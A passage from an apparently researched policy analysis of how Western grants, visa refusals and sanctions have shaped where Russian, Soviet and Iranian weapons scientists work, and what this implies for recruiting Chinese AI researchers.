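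The centers paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. Senior specialists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by Congress's audit agency. Few jobs at home paid as much, so a modest American budget could pay many of them.

Early evaluations were favorable. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) reported that the center had already supported about 12,500 scientists and engineers, typically for half their working time, and had met its main goal of offering them civilian work. The council's committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. It thought they had become less likely to emigrate, "except, perhaps, to Europe or the United States". Alessi and Lehman's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998) credited the center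 with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home. But neither evaluation could establish how many of them would have gone to a hostile state without the money.

About 6,500 of the former Soviet Union's estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, or 9 to 22 percent, worked on American-funded projects in 2000. Three quarters of the participants spent four and a half months or less on the projects that year, and GAO found that the State Department knew little about what they did the rest of the time. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defense ministry had never submitted a proposal, so the program may have missed some of the people who most worried US officials.

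The Energy Department ran a similar program, and its record was worse. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined projects that had paid about 6,450 people and found that more than half had never claimed weapons experience. About 970 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists who might otherwise have emigrated to the West. By then, a senior Russian nuclear official thought the program was no longer relevant because Russia's economy was strong and the scientists no longer posed a risk.

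Paying scientists to stay in Russia therefore had an unintended effect. A grant helped American security if it went to a weapons specialist tempted to work for Iran, but if it went to a 28-year-old physicist who would otherwise have moved to Boston, it kept a capable researcher in a Russian weapons institute at American expense.

#### Ball and Gerber's survey

Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber collected the best evidence on whether grants changed scientists' intentions. Until then, as they wrote in a memo for the research network PONARS Eurasia, they had seen no evidence that the Western programs were effective. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been turned down, and the rest had never applied. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, reported that one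 in five would consider working in a so-called rogue state. Ball gave more detail in a 2004 talk, summarized in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

| Respondents | Would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea |
|---|---|
| All | 21% |
| Had received a Western grant | 12% |
| Had never received a Western grant | 25% |

The last two figures would average about 18.5 percent across the sample, so the 21 percent must come from a slightly different calculation.

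Ball concluded that "the programs work". The 13-point gap is consistent with that, but scientists who won Western grants may already have differed from the others. They may have been better researchers with more to lose, or have liked the West enough to apply. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. This comparison partly controls for ability, since both groups had persuaded a funder to support them, but not for attitudes, since a scientist who disliked the West would have been less likely to seek its money.

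Respondents who had done weapons-related research were as willing to go as the others. Older scientists, women and people in or near Moscow were less willing. The nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the specialists with the most dangerous knowledge. The State Department program that the survey evaluated also paid for it. Respondents who would consider a job in Iran might not have taken one, just as most Chinese-origin scientists who thought about leaving America stayed.

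A separate grant program provides stronger causal evidence, though about a different outcome. Shortly after the Soviet Union broke up, the financier George Soros funded grants for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, with eligibility set by a formula. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) compared scientists who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed, since the two groups should have been nearly alike except for the money. For scientists near the cutoff, the grants more than doubled publications and significantly raised the likelihood of staying in science, and the effects lasted. By keeping people in research, these small grants plausibly also kept some from working for hostile employers, but Ganguli did not test this.

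### Russian scientists since 2022

Russian scientists who wanted to leave after the invasion of Ukraine faced much stiffer competition for Western academic jobs than those who had left in the 1990s, as well as visa limits and long security checks. Orlova (2026), in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*, cites preliminary estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 left. Many of them later returned to Russia. In some areas of mathematics, physics and chemistry, Russia still offered leading scientists better working conditions than they could expect in the West.

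Orlova considers the loss small for the country but severe for some laboratories at top universities, where about 30 percent of staff changed affiliation. Nobody seems to have counted AI specialists separately. The closest figure is from Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, who said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left that year and not returned. Most of them would not have been AI researchers, and he said most still worked for Russian companies.

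Western governments and universities ended most formal cooperation in 2022, and by April 2026, 55 Russian research and educational organizations were each on at least one Western sanctions list. Russian universities turned to China. According to Orlova, joint papers with Chinese colleagues reached a 22 percent share, more than with any other country. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology has signed agreements covering AI and quantum technology, and laboratories at Skoltech, a technology university founded with MIT's help, now do research with Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Orlova argues that isolation has not weakened Russia's natural sciences and has brought them closer to the state's military aims.

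In *Confrontation or Obscurity?*, Dezhina (2024) expects more lasting damage. Her 2022 survey of 1,967 highly productive Russian scientists found that 73 percent had trouble getting equipment, materials, software or literature, and 56 percent felt the loss of foreign ties. She thinks Russia can partly replace its suppliers, but ties with China and India cannot fully make up for lost contact with the most advanced laboratories. Her sample had too many social scientists and too few natural scientists, so it may understate how much the broken ties mattered in fields such as physics.

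Russia's own government has also tied scientists more closely to the state. At least 40 are in detention, 14 of them on treason charges, according to Orlova. A 2025 law requires the security service, the FSB, to approve foreigners' participation in certain research. Contact with friendly countries can be dangerous too. The Free Russia Foundation's *Their Minds Only Work Backward in Time* cites the case of the physicist Dmitry Kolker, whom the authorities accused of revealing secrets to China. Russian scientists who stop writing to Western colleagues may therefore be doing so out of fear of the FSB rather than hostility to the West.

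#### A plasma physicist with interviews in China

Nikita Asmedianov's case is unusually direct evidence that a restriction can send a scientist toward a rival state. He worked for six years at a nuclear physics institute in Novosibirsk and left Russia in September 2022, four days after the government announced mobilization. He then did doctoral research at the Technion, a university in Israel, where he published 14 papers on how wires and foils behave under sudden, extreme energy. T-invariant's *The Passport Black Mark* describes his job search.

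Israeli universities and companies were interested in Asmedianov, but he could not stay long term without citizenship. Research centers in Hamburg and Grenoble did not reply to him. A French nuclear fusion start-up then offered him a job, and he applied for a European work permit. France refused, saying he posed a risk to its people. The start-up withdrew its offer and dismissed its other Russian staff. Asmedianov has appealed the refusal. He doesn't want to return to Russia, and his upcoming interviews are in China. France also refused a Russian colleague from the same laboratory, who has an offer from the United Arab Emirates.

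T-invariant links such refusals to the European Union's September 2025 expansion of its export controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Some institutions have applied the controls very broadly. The University of Bonn, for example, barred 65 Russian master's students from a whole track in communication management.

Family, language and a good offer may all draw a Chinese scientist home. Asmedianov has no such ties to China, and he had already started work for the French company, so the refusal itself very likely changed his path. It also prevented little of the transfer that supporters of restrictions worry about, because he had already learned to build the equipment in Novosibirsk and Haifa and lost only what he would have learned in France.

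However, he has not moved to China. He may win his appeal or find work somewhere else, and his colleague's offer came from a country that is not a rival of the West. T-invariant chose him to illustrate a problem, so his story doesn't show how often such refusals happen or where most rejected Russians go. Orlova, whose paper describes the same barriers, heads T-invariant, so the two accounts aren't independent. His case is also harder than most because he wrote software that models explosions. Although he did only open research, a cautious official could reasonably worry about its military uses. A language-model researcher would probably face fewer objections. T-invariant says that Russian IT specialists and theoreticians find jobs more easily than experimental physicists.

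Measuring displacement properly would require tracking all the Russian scientists whom Western employers wanted to hire but governments turned away. If 50 of 1,000 such scientists went to China, the rules would have kept the other 950 out of sensitive jobs without helping Beijing, though most of them might have done useful and harmless work in the West.

### Iranian scientists

American law has treated Iranian students more strictly than Chinese ones, at least in a few subjects. Since 2012 it has required officials to refuse visas to Iranians who want to study for careers in Iran's energy sector or in nuclear science or engineering there. This test depends on an applicant's plans, whereas Proclamation 10043 depends on where a Chinese applicant has studied or worked. To get a student visa, an Iranian nuclear engineer must normally show that she intends to leave the United States after her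 degree, but if she says she will use the degree in Iran, the 2012 law bars her. In June 2025 a much broader presidential proclamation suspended entry for most Iranians, whatever their field.

Sanctions on Iranian universities have been narrower than those on Russian ones. According to Dezhina, the United States put only four Iranian universities, all tied to the defense ministry, on its main sanctions list. In 45 years of sanctions, Iran never lost access to Web of Science or Scopus, the main databases of scientific papers, while Russia lost both within months. Iranians also kept working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and alongside Israelis at a research facility in Jordan, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2022 Wiped Out a Decade of Progress in Russian Science* (2023). CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024.

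Michael Finn, who studied foreign graduates for the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, found that about nine in ten Iranians who earned American doctorates in science and engineering were still in the United States five years after graduating. Iran therefore lost most of these graduates' work through ordinary university admissions. The figure covers only Iranians who got visas, and people working on Iran's nuclear program had little chance of getting one.

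American intelligence officers tried to recruit from that group. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2007 that the CIA had begun a secret effort two years earlier to persuade people with knowledge of the nuclear program to defect, and that fewer than six well-placed Iranians had done so. In his 2017 book *Spy Schools*, the journalist Daniel Golden described how the agency staged academic conferences abroad so that its officers could approach Iranian scientists away from their guards. Both accounts rely on former officials and other insiders, who may exaggerate or hide what the effort achieved.

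In the best-known case, Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and later surfaced in the United States. He said that American agents had kidnapped him, while American officials said he had come freely and that the CIA had paid him for information. His wife and son were still in Iran, where even a generous American offer could not protect them. He went home in 2010, and Iran hanged him in 2016.

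### What carries over to AI

The ISTC could influence weapons scientists cheaply because their own state had almost stopped paying them. That approach would not work on AI researchers in Beijing, because Chinese companies and universities pay well and an American grant to do harmless work at home would be much smaller than a Tencent salary. Russia's position since 2022 has been closer to China's, because Moscow can still fund the fields it cares about. Even so, Gusev estimated in *Sanctions against Russian science* that a pay cut could shrink Russia's research workforce by as much as 80 percent. China shows no sign of making such a cut in AI.

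The United States has much more influence over the value of a career in the West than over the value of one in a scientist's home country. A Russian physicist who loses a job in France may move to China or the Emirates or change profession, but a Chinese AI researcher who loses a job in California often finds that the best remaining offer is at home. Turning away a Chinese applicant is therefore more likely to help the applicant's home state than turning away a Russian one.

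The number of countries that refuse the same person also matters. Asmedianov turned to China only after failing to find a lasting job in Israel or Europe. American rules on Chinese students have so far left Britain, Canada and Australia as alternatives, and most of the doctoral students who stopped choosing American programs after 2016 seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries. If those countries copied the American rules, the United States would have less reason to fear that rejected students would study there and then take their skills to China, but more of those students would probably stay in China from the start.

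None of this helps people who cannot leave. Soviet scientists emigrated in large numbers only after Moscow relaxed its exit rules, and Amiri's case shows how a government can use relatives to pressure someone already abroad. China's new travel limits on leading AI staff, which in some cases extend to their spouses and children, work in a similar way. A DeepSeek engineer offered a job at an American laboratory and a green card might still be unable to leave China. As those limits tighten, a welcoming visa policy will do less to draw people out of China and more to keep those already abroad.
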